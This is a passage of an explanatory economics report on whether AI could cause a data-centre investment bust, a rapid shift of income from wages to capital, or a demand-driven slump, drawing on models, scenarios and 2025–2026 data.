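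Central banks have focused on share prices and debt. The Bank of England warned in December 2025 that American shares were close to their most expensive since the dot-com bubble, and that AI companies' growing debts could turn a fall in share prices into losses for lenders. AI firms rose from 24 percent of the American stock market's value in 2022 to 40 percent in 2025, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. The BIS adds that households hold more shares relative to their income than they used to, so a crash could reduce their spending more than past crashes did.

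By the IMF's October meeting, worries about borrowing costs and the labs' profits had pushed down chip makers' shares and the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers. Two Australian data-centre companies had postponed their stock market listings. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, thought some turbulence was unavoidable even if AI eventually pays off, because people expect results too soon and may withdraw when they don't see them. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, also thought short-term bumps were possible but expected AI to expand what the economy can produce.

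### A bust in one year

The table shows a severe case for the United States, assuming GDP of $31.5 trillion, the figure Wachter and Wachter use for 2026. It counts all of the five companies' spending as American, which overstates the loss.

| Step | Assumption | Billion dollars | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending falls | From 755 in 2026 to its 2024 level of 226 in 2027 | 529 | 1.7 |
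| Part lost by American producers | Half of the fall is in imported equipment | 265 | 0.8 |
| Households spend less | Shares fall 26 percent and households cut spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar lost, half of it in the first year | 212 | 0.7 |
| Further losses | Each dollar lost in the previous two rows costs another 50 cents | 238 | 0.8 |
| Total loss to American producers | No help from the Federal Reserve or Congress, and no lender fails | 715 | 2.3 |

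Equipment is two-thirds of the cost of a campus, and the import share is based on the assumption that foreign factories make three-quarters of that equipment. Households hold $51 trillion of shares and funds, the figure used in the earlier Econbrowser calculation. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2027, so a loss of this size would cancel a year's growth.

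The result is sensitive to what goes in. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Loss in the first year, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| AI spending takes three years to fall | 1.4 |
| Three-quarters of the fall is in imported equipment | 1.6 |
| Share prices do not fall | 1.3 |
| Share prices fall by 50 percent | 3.2 |

The fall in investment assumed here is probably too fast. Telecom companies cut their spending by about 60 percent over two years, whereas in this example the hyperscalers cut theirs by 70 percent in one. They would also need to replace chips. If two-thirds of the $1.1 trillion they spend in 2025 and 2026 goes on equipment that lasts five years, replacing it would cost about $150 billion a year. That would leave little of a $226 billion budget for anything else, unless the companies kept old chips running longer.

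The estimated loss is also too large because it leaves out the Federal Reserve's response. In Furman's simulation, which includes a central bank response, the end of the boom lowers first-year growth by only half a percentage point. But the Fed may have less room to cut interest rates than in 2001, because high oil prices are pushing up inflation and a deep cut could add to it. A failure among lenders would also make the loss larger than either calculation suggests.

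### Rich companies and imported chips

Many economists doubt that a bust would do so much damage. The companies at the centre of this boom are far richer than Jay Cooke's bank or the telecom start-ups were. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at Moody's, noted in October that the large hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash. They also have profitable businesses that do not depend on AI, so most could write off a bad investment and keep paying their debts.

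Oracle is in a weaker position than the other four. It expects revenue of $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $67 billion, but Wachter and Wachter estimate its capital spending for 2027 at $105 billion. Contractors, landlords and companies such as CoreWeave don't have the hyperscalers' savings either. A chain of failures is less likely to start with the largest companies because they are wealthy, but they could still cause one among their suppliers by cancelling orders.

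Imports are the other reason to expect limited damage. If an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, which counts only domestic production, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP. Estimates that overlook this overstate the boom's importance. Van Nieuwerburgh, for example, credits AI infrastructure with essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025.

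Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money is spent on imports. Adding the effect of higher share prices brings the gain to about 0.6 percent. If a bust only reversed that gain, the loss would be about a quarter of that in the worked example.

The economy could lose more in a sudden bust than it gained in the boom, though, as happened in the imaginary economy at the start. If high interest rates have held back American house building and factories, those industries would need a year or more to recover after the data-centre orders stopped.

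It is uncertain how much the boom has held back other investment. Across 32 economies, Aldasoro and colleagues find that those better prepared for AI also tend to have higher total investment, which suggests that AI spending has not replaced other kinds. But in the United States, other private investment has fallen as a share of GDP, and the American evidence matters more because the country's boom is much larger. A slow end to the boom would probably cost about as much as Furman's estimate implies. A sudden end with a crash in share prices could cost closer to the amount in the worked example, minus whatever the Federal Reserve offset.

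Imports shift the loss from American producers to foreign ones. About 60 percent of US imports of AI-related goods come from Asia. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier. Five companies earned 43 percent of the country's export revenue in the first quarter, up from 27 percent two years before.

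## Could AI quickly move income from labour to capital?

An AI boom that pays off for investors could still hurt people who live on wages. During British industrialisation, the owners of capital prospered for decades while pay lagged behind output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 to see whether AI could cause a similar shift within a few years. The Anthropic Institute, which published it, belongs to the AI developer Anthropic and so has an interest in the subject, but the equations are public and readers can change the assumptions.

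### Which tasks go to machines

In the model, all work consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Employers give each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. AI counts as a machine, so what firms pay for it goes to the owners of capital.

Suppose a company pays lawyers $100 to review contracts, and AI can do the same work for $64. The company switches, and the lawyers lose the whole $100. They would lose the same amount if AI cost $99. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it takes over people's work without saving much. AI can also help the lawyers work faster, which economists call augmentation, and the company then still pays them.

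Where the savings go depends on the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how much more of a task firms buy when it becomes cheaper than others. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. At that value, if the price of the contract reviews falls from $100 to $64, the company buys about 25 percent more of them and spends about $80. The other $20 goes to other tasks, many of which people still do. With an elasticity above 1, the company would spend more on contract reviews than before and less on everything else. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, so labour's share could fall further than the model predicts.

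Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated that new tasks for people in the United States roughly kept pace with automated tasks between 1947 and 1987, but that between 1987 and 2017 there were only about half as many new tasks as automated ones.

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI takes over tasks only in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. These employ 62 percent of American workers. Cooks, builders and lorry drivers therefore keep all their tasks, and their labour becomes scarcer relative to everything else.

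### Why scarce capital favours its owners

Allen argued that wages grew slowly in industrial Britain because owners collected the gains from new machines while equipment was scarce. His explanation also applies in this model. If builders can supply computers and data centres at the old price, the whole gain from AI reaches workers through lower prices and higher pay. But if building takes years, firms bid up the rent on existing equipment, and its owners keep part of the gain.

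The elasticity of capital supply measures how quickly this scarcity eases. It is the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price of capital rises by 1 percent. Korinek and colleagues set it at 3, half of a long-run estimate by other economists. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would produce a smaller response, but argue that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that suppliers can build it within a year or two.

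In their middle scenario, AI would raise wages by about 5.5 percent by 2030 if the rental price of capital did not change. But the rental price rises by 4.6 percent, so wages rise by only about 2 percent. As owners build more capital, the rental price falls back and workers receive the rest of the gain. Korinek and colleagues cite a result by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning that new technology cannot lower the average wage if any amount of capital is available at an unchanged return.

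### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions and attach no probabilities to them. The table shows the most important ones.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
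| Part of this that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Fall in the cost of a task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

All the scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of work and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. The 14 percent figure comes mainly from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude at work, and the one-tenth figure from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. By 2030, the use of AI would have to grow about threefold in the modest scenario, ninefold in the substantial one and more than twentyfold in the extreme one.

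| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total pay, compared with no AI | | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Income from capital, compared with no AI | | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
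| Wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Suppose the economy would have produced 100 units without AI, with 60 going to labour. In the extreme scenario it produces 132, and labour's 45 percent share is about 59 units. Before rounding, total pay is half a percent higher than without AI, so workers as a group earn about the same. Owners of capital receive 73 units instead of 40, so essentially the whole increase in output goes to them.

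Within that total, a large amount of income shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. Cognitive workers would have earned about 37 of the 60 units without AI, but in the extreme scenario they earn about 26, while other workers earn about 34 instead of 23. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent ahead. That is roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare, its public pension and health insurance programmes for older people.

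Whether cognitive workers lose pay or jobs depends on how quickly their wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year wages close half of the gap to the level that would restore full employment. In the extreme scenario, this leaves 17.9 percent of cognitive workers unemployed. If wages adjusted at once, only 2.6 percent would be unemployed, but cognitive pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages closed only a tenth of the gap each year, pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24 percent would be unemployed.

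### Where the 15 points come from

We can trace the fall in the labour share using the model's formula. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all work and does 90 percent of that alone, so it automates 27 percent of the work that people used to do. Labour earned 60 percent of national income, so the pay for the automated work was 16.2 percent of national income. The table shows how much of this pay goes to the owners of capital.

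| Points of national income | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the automated tasks before AI | 1.2 | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| Gain to capital, after lower prices and new tasks | 0.4 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra gain because capital is scarce | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Total fall in the labour share | 0.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |

Most of the fall in the extreme scenario would happen even if capital were plentiful. New tasks make a large difference in the modest scenario, where they return half of the automated work to people, but the extreme scenario includes no new tasks.

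The fall also comes late. The scenarios hardly differ until the end of 2027, because AI does little of the work before then. In the extreme scenario, the equations give a labour share of about 56 percent at the start of 2028 and a fall of about 11 points over the next two years. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls by about 2.6 points over the same two years, roughly six times the typical American pace since 1996, as Karabarbounis measured it. Either fall would count as sudden by the two-year standard. In the modest scenario, the labour share falls at about the same slow pace as before.

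### If owners cannot build fast enough

Korinek and colleagues also ran the extreme scenario with other elasticities of capital supply.

| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Return on capital after depreciation | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |
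| Labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |

A plentiful supply of capital protects wages much better than it protects labour's share of income. If the supply is unlimited, the average wage is 30 percent higher than without AI, but labour receives less than half of income. If the elasticity of capital supply is 1, wages fall in absolute terms even though GDP is a fifth larger.

The elasticity of 3 looks too high for the extreme scenario. In the model, the capital stock is 3.5 times annual GDP, and by 2030 AI makes it 56 percent larger than it would otherwise be. For an economy of $31.5 trillion, that is more than $60 trillion of additional buildings and equipment. Paying for this by 2030 would take about half of American GDP every year. By comparison, all the data centres companies plan to build worldwide would cost a little over $10 trillion over seven years. The comparison is rough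 because the model has only one kind of capital, and chips that improve quickly could do the same work for less money.

The model takes the amount of work that AI does as given, so a shortage of computers only raises their rent. In practice, a shortage would also stop some firms from using AI. Chip makers and electricity grids are already short of capacity, so this would probably slow automation long before AI did 30 percent of the work. If automation happened that fast anyway, workers would probably do worse than in the main results, because owners could charge more for scarce equipment.

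Workers can also lose a lot when AI is only moderately useful. Korinek and colleagues combined the capability, adoption and cost savings of the substantial scenario with the automation share, slow job search and lack of new tasks of the extreme scenario, and set the elasticity of capital supply to 1. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but labour receives about 56 units instead of 60. Holding cognitive workers' income at its old level would take 84 percent of the gain in GDP, compared with just over a third in the extreme scenario.

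### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues leave out business cycles and disruption in financial markets, so an investment bust can't happen in their model. They also leave out falling demand, so firms sell whatever they can produce, even when almost a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed and spending less. Including these effects would probably make the first years of the extreme scenario worse, since a slump in sales would put other workers out of work too.

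The model also understates the cost of changing occupation. In the model, an office manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas studies of displaced workers find losses of 10 to 20 percent, concentrated among those who change occupation. The model accounts for the time it takes to find a job in a new occupation, but not for starting on lower pay.

Korinek and colleagues end their analysis in 2030 mainly because their model assumes that robots do not improve. This assumption matters most for the workers who gain, such as cooks and builders. If their wages rose by a third, employers would have a strong reason to automate their jobs next.

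AI also speeds up research only a little in the model. Korinek and colleagues keep research separate from automation, so a discovery makes every worker more productive but does not let AI do more tasks. They say their estimate of the effect on innovation is probably too low. Any acceleration from AI that improves itself must be built into the model's assumptions.

These gaps have different implications, and the largest uncertainty is still how much of the economy's work AI will do by 2030.

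### Would slow tasks hold back the shift?

Acemoglu expects AI to change the economy little over the next decade. He estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the savings on that work. In the modest scenario, AI does 4 percent of the work, the gain on each task is about 30 percent, and labour is 60 percent of costs, so productivity rises by about 0.7 percent.

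Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach but questioned some of his inputs, and arrived at 0.7 points. Acemoglu's estimate depends on how much work firms could profitably give to AI, so a newer measure of what AI can do would change the answer without changing the method.

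Charles Jones, who is also an author of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti have a different reason to expect slow change. They regard tasks as links in a chain, in which the weakest ones limit the whole. A hospital whose paperwork takes no time at all still cannot treat more patients than its nurses can look after. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, output would be multiplied by

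(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Infinitely productive software, which makes up about 2 percent of the economy, would raise GDP by 2 percent if σ were 0.5. For cognitive work worth a third of GDP, the gain would be less than a fifth with Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3. It would be 50 percent with a value of 0.5, and output would more than triple with 0.75. The argument for slow growth therefore depends heavily on a number that economists have not pinned down.

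Jones and Tonetti chose their value partly by studying the past. They estimate that the productivity of machines at their tasks grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would have disappeared. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". When they halve the estimated rate of automation, the gap in productivity growth between machines and people almost disappears.

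Jones and Tonetti then projected the same process forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and incomes explode around 2060.

Weak links also affect who gets the income. As machines improve, their work becomes cheaper, and customers spend a larger share of their money on what people still do. In Jones and Tonetti's projection, the capital share can rise to 100 percent, stay near its present level or fall to zero, depending on whether machines eventually do every task. If the historical pattern holds, these paths look almost identical for 75 years, so we cannot tell from past data which one we are on.

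In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only once AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these bottlenecks.

But labour's share of income could fall quickly even if output rises slowly. When AI replaces the $100 lawyers at a cost of $99, output hardly changes, but almost all of their pay moves to the owners of capital. Jones and Tonetti give good reasons to doubt that GDP will soon grow by 15 percent a year, but those reasons are less relevant to how quickly firms will hand over tasks that AI can already do slightly more cheaply.

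### Could labour's share fall to zero?

Some economists expect labour's share of income to shrink towards zero eventually. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are possible examples. In the model, firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. People may keep other work, such as hospitality and the arts, but its value does not grow with the economy.

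Nobody would then pay a worker more than it costs to have computers do the same job. Suppose replacing all the country's workers would take 100 units of computing power, and each unit produces one unit of income. Workers would then earn 100 in total, however much computing power the economy has. That is half of all income if the economy has 100 units of computing power, 10 percent if it has 900, and 1 percent if it has 9,900. Restrepo calculates that workers' average pay would be higher than before such AI existed, but would no longer grow with the economy.

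Restrepo argues that computers would eventually have to do some of every essential task, because the number of people is limited and a task left entirely to them would hold back the rest of the economy. In his account, people therefore could not keep an essential task to themselves, even though trade theory shows that a country can gain by specialising even if its partner is better at everything.

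Restrepo's result describes a distant limit, with no date for reaching it. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the billions of people at work. The comparison may understate what computers can do, since AI could need much less computing power than a brain for many jobs. The figure for the world's computers also dates from 2023, and capacity has grown quickly since.

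*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of inequality. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past, when capital and labour depended on each other. A hammer is worth little without someone to use it, so each extra hammer made workers more valuable. If machines could work without people, owners could keep accumulating them without making labour more valuable. They conclude that a worldwide progressive tax on capital would then be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

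*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) breaks this argument into parts, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. If a chip costs 100, lasts five years and earns 25 a year, its owner has to set aside 20 a year for a replacement and keeps 5. If most of a large capital share went to replacing worn-out chips, it would enrich owners much less than the same share earned from land.

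Critics of the zero-share prediction also expect owners to keep building machines until they are cheap and plentiful. This should raise wages, but in the models it does not restore labour's share. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union with capital available at a fixed world price. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 percentage points of tasks in private firms and 2.5 points in public services. Output grows by 12 percent and wages rise, but labour's share falls. If the capital stock cannot grow, wages fall too.

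People may also spend more on services that only humans can provide, or that they prefer humans to provide. As wages rise, health care and education become more expensive relative to manufactured goods and take up more of total spending, which economists call the Baumol effect. Bastani and colleagues calculate that this adds less than 0.1 percentage points of national income to public deficits. That is far too little to offset the income moving to capital, although the effect could be larger over several decades or if AI automated much more private work.

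How much a lower labour share harms households also depends on who owns the machines. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in skill and wealth. Automation eventually lowers both consumption and the capital stock if few households own the gains, old equipment becomes obsolete quickly and workers struggle to retrain. Both rise if ownership is wider and productivity gains are larger. The paper places the United States near the boundary between these two cases, but many of the model's key values are assumptions.

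In a country that imports AI, part of the income may go abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that foreign owners collect licence fees for AI equal to about an eighth of output. Taxes on domestic companies or robots largely miss these fees. Workers in the importing country could lose income without any local shareholder gaining it.

### The labour share since 1975

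The scenarios look extreme by historical standards. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. In the substantial scenario, it falls by almost 4 points in four years. In the extreme scenario, it falls by three times as much as it did in those 37 years.

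Economists still disagree about why labour's share of income fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the decline to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1, meaning that when equipment gets cheaper, firms buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of 0.4 to 0.5, which would mean that cheaper equipment raises labour's share.

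Automation could reconcile the evidence, because labour's share can fall when machines take over new tasks, even if firms cannot easily replace workers in the tasks that remain. Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that fewer new tasks appeared after 1987 fits this account. Wossnig cites a third explanation from Matthew Rognlie, who found in 2015 that much of the rise in the capital share came from housing and from firms charging prices further above their costs, neither of which has much to do with machines replacing people.

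The American labour share has fallen unusually fast in the past year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 percent of business output in the last quarter of 2025, 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and a record low of 52.7 percent in the third quarter, revised down from 53.0 percent. That is a fall of 1.1 points in three quarters, which would amount to about 3 points in two years if it continued at the same pace. According to Main Street Independent, 2026 is also on track to be the only year since 1929 in which employees' pay and benefits make up less than half of domestic income.

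Quarterly figures are too unreliable to extrapolate like this. The Bureau had published a figure of 52.8 percent for the second quarter. It must have revised that upwards, because it later called its first estimate for the third quarter, 53.0 percent, a record low. Revisions of a few tenths of a point are large compared with the change itself.

AI probably explains only part of the fall. Even with the extreme scenario's inputs, Korinek and colleagues' equations imply that AI lowered the labour share by less than a percentage point between 2024 and mid-2026. Output per hour grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices grew by only 0.7 percent. AI could have contributed to that gap by helping firms produce more without hiring, but expensive oil also raises consumer prices and the profits of American oil producers. The data-centre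 boom also lowers this measure of the labour share by adding to depreciation.

If AI were the main cause, pay in cognitive occupations should be falling behind pay in other jobs, as it does in all three scenarios. Slow wage growth across all occupations would point more towards inflation or firms' pricing power.

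## The 2026 scenario of an AI-driven slump, tested step by step

Korinek and colleagues assume that firms can sell everything they produce, however much pay AI takes from workers. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) described a world in which they cannot. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, wrote the essay as a market report from June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. In the story, AI works as well as investors hoped, and the economy collapses because of it:

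1. By late 2025, AI programming tools are good enough for companies to build software they used to rent. Software suppliers have to cut their prices and their staff.
2. Companies lay off office workers during 2026. Profits and share prices rise, and the savings pay for more AI.
3. The people who lost their jobs spend less. A product manager on $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and others like her push down the pay of existing drivers. A recession begins by the second quarter of 2027.
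4. Companies that sell to households lose revenue, so they buy more AI and cut more staff.
5. Software companies default on their loans, and life insurers that hold the debt lose money. Share prices crash in November 2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 percent, shares are 38 percent below their peak, and lenders worry about the mortgages of well-paid professionals.

In the 2026 scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. The fall is slower in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where the share is down only about 4 points at the start of 2028.

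### One bad Monday

The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On Monday 23 February the three main American share indices each fell by more than 1 percent, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Some companies named in the essay fell further. The delivery company DoorDash lost 6.6 percent and American Express more than 6.5 percent, according to The Edge Singapore. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

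Investors had other reasons to sell that day. *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) also mentions President Donald Trump's decision to raise global tariffs to 15 percent. IBM fell 13 percent, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic said that its programming tool could help modernise old software that runs mainly on IBM computers. In June, the essay's publisher, Citrini, still expected American shares to rise (*Macro Memo*, 2026).

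### The first rebuttals

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within two days. In its *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), Frank Flight argued that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no help from governments, few opportunities for new investment and unlimited computing power. He thought automation would slow itself, because companies automating quickly would bid up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks. Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist of the payments company Stripe, wrote on X that AI would probably not be radically different from earlier shocks.

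Flight also argued that the essay breaks the rules of accounting. Everything an economy produces counts as bought, even if a firm only adds it to its own stocks, so measured output cannot keep rising while total spending collapses. This is a good objection to "ghost GDP", the essay's phrase for output that never reaches households. But it does not rule out the slump, because output in the essay's scenario starts to fall in 2027. Accounting rules allow output to fall below capacity, as when an economy that could produce 110 units produces and sells only 93.

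Other commentators thought a slower version was more likely. The analyst Paul Kedrosky compared it to the Engels' pause in industrial Britain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Allen believes the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. During one, workers can lose ground for fifty years without a crash.

### Are companies cutting staff?

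Some companies already credit AI with large layoffs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its head, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Such announcements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, since a company that hired too many people would rather credit AI than admit the mistake.

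Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year and that daily use of AI at work was stable. Those figures suggest that the layoffs in the essay had not begun by February, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the more capable models that followed.

Later evidence is mixed. In August 2026, a paper by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could not detect a fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially. Young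 Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs that AI hardly affects, which suggests another cause. The BIS finds that American industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth and slower employment growth.

Most likely, some employers are hiring fewer beginners but keeping their experienced staff. In the essay, the people who lose their jobs are well-paid professionals with large mortgages, and beginners earn and spend much less than they do. A hiring freeze can still shrink a workforce quickly, though. If a tenth of an office's staff leave each year and nobody replaces them, the office shrinks by almost a fifth in two years without any dismissals.

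### How fast can people find other work?

The essay assumes that most displaced office workers cannot find comparable jobs, because AI also learns to do the new ones. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) makes the milder assumption that retraining works but places are limited. In its model, AI eventually takes over 35 percent of work. A tenth of that shift has already happened at the start, and only the speed of the rest varies.

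Displaced workers queue for retraining. In the main case, the retraining system can return at most 2.6 percent of the workforce to jobs each year, the same as the peak rate of displacement if adoption is slow. Without a queue, retraining and finding a job would take about ten months on average. As the queue grows, more people retire early or claim disability benefits.

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
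|---|---|---|
| Years to go from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Peak displacement, percent of workforce a year | 2.6 | 8.75 |
| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| The same people per 100 in the original workforce | 2.5 | 8.2 |

AI replaces the same number of workers on both paths, but more than three times as many never return to work on the fast path. With half as many retraining places, 24.4 percent of replaced workers never return on the slower path and 45.3 percent never return on the fast path.

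Fast adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner, by about five years at the halfway point. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI would have to raise labour productivity by 12.0 percent at full adoption for the fast path to cover its extra losses and produce more in total. The threshold falls to 7.2 percent after counting the free time of people who leave work, valued at 58 percent of earnings. Levy Yeyati takes low and high gains of 4.1 and 9.4 percent from estimates by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Even the high gain would not raise total output.

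The essay's two-year timetable is closer to a third path, in which adoption goes from 10 to 90 percent in just over two years. Moving from the fast path to this one would require gains of 17.5 percent, or 11.0 percent if free time is included.

These thresholds are rough. Nobody has measured how many workers the whole economy can retrain in a year, so Levy Yeyati tries several values. The 7.2 percent falls to 3.8 if AI eventually does 25 percent of work and rises to 9.9 if it does 45 percent. The model begins when AI has already taken over 3.5 percent of work, while Korinek and colleagues estimate that people were using it for only 1.4 percent in mid-2026, so there may be time to add retraining places. Employers have little reason to pay for them, because a company that dismisses someone at the peak of the slow path does not bear the cost of making everyone else wait longer. Levy Yeyati puts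 that cost at 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the dismissed worker's own loss.

### Lost workers, lost customers

Citrini Research estimates that a 2 percent fall in office employment would cut discretionary spending, meaning spending on things people can do without, by 3 to 4 percent. In the essay, office workers account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending, so if 2 percent of them stopped all such spending, the total would fall by 1.5 percent. The rest, at least half of the estimated drop, would require the people who lost their jobs to have been unusually well paid, or their colleagues to save more because they feared losing their own jobs. Both are plausible.

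Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas explain why companies would keep laying off workers even if they could see that layoffs would cost them customers. Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI does the same job for 30. The worker gets back 30 percent of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Replacing the worker saves the employer 70 and costs the industry 35 in sales. If the industry has seven equal firms, the employer loses only 5 of those 35 and its six rivals lose the other 30, so the employer still gains by replacing the worker.

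Integrating AI gets harder with each additional task, so firms eventually stop automating. The table uses the paper's illustrative values, in which integration alone would cost a firm half of its original wage bill if it automated every task.

| Per 100 of original wages | No automation | Firms decide together | Each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit | 0 | +6.1 | +1.6 |
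| Workers' income | 100 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

Owners and workers are both worse off when each firm decides alone than when firms decide together. An agreement to automate less would fail, because every firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on rivals, which is 30 in this example. A basic income would help people who lost their jobs, but the employer would still compare 70 with 5 when deciding whether to automate.

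The model covers a single industry and assumes that owners buy nothing from it. In reality they would buy some of its products, and their other spending would be income for workers elsewhere. The model therefore explains well why foresight alone would not stop companies, but it can't be used to estimate how deep a national slump would be.

In the BIS's long-run version of this problem, which it calls a demand bottleneck, firms stop developing new automation technology once too few customers are left to buy what it produces. In its simulation, output growth rises above the historical 2 percent a year and later falls below it.

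In the BIS's account, losing customers slows automation, whereas in the essay it makes companies automate faster. Both could be right at different times. A company can save money by replacing a clerk with existing software even if its sales are falling, but developing new software is worthwhile only if there will be customers for it. The essay's spiral is therefore more believable over two years than over twenty.

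### A small shift and a large slump

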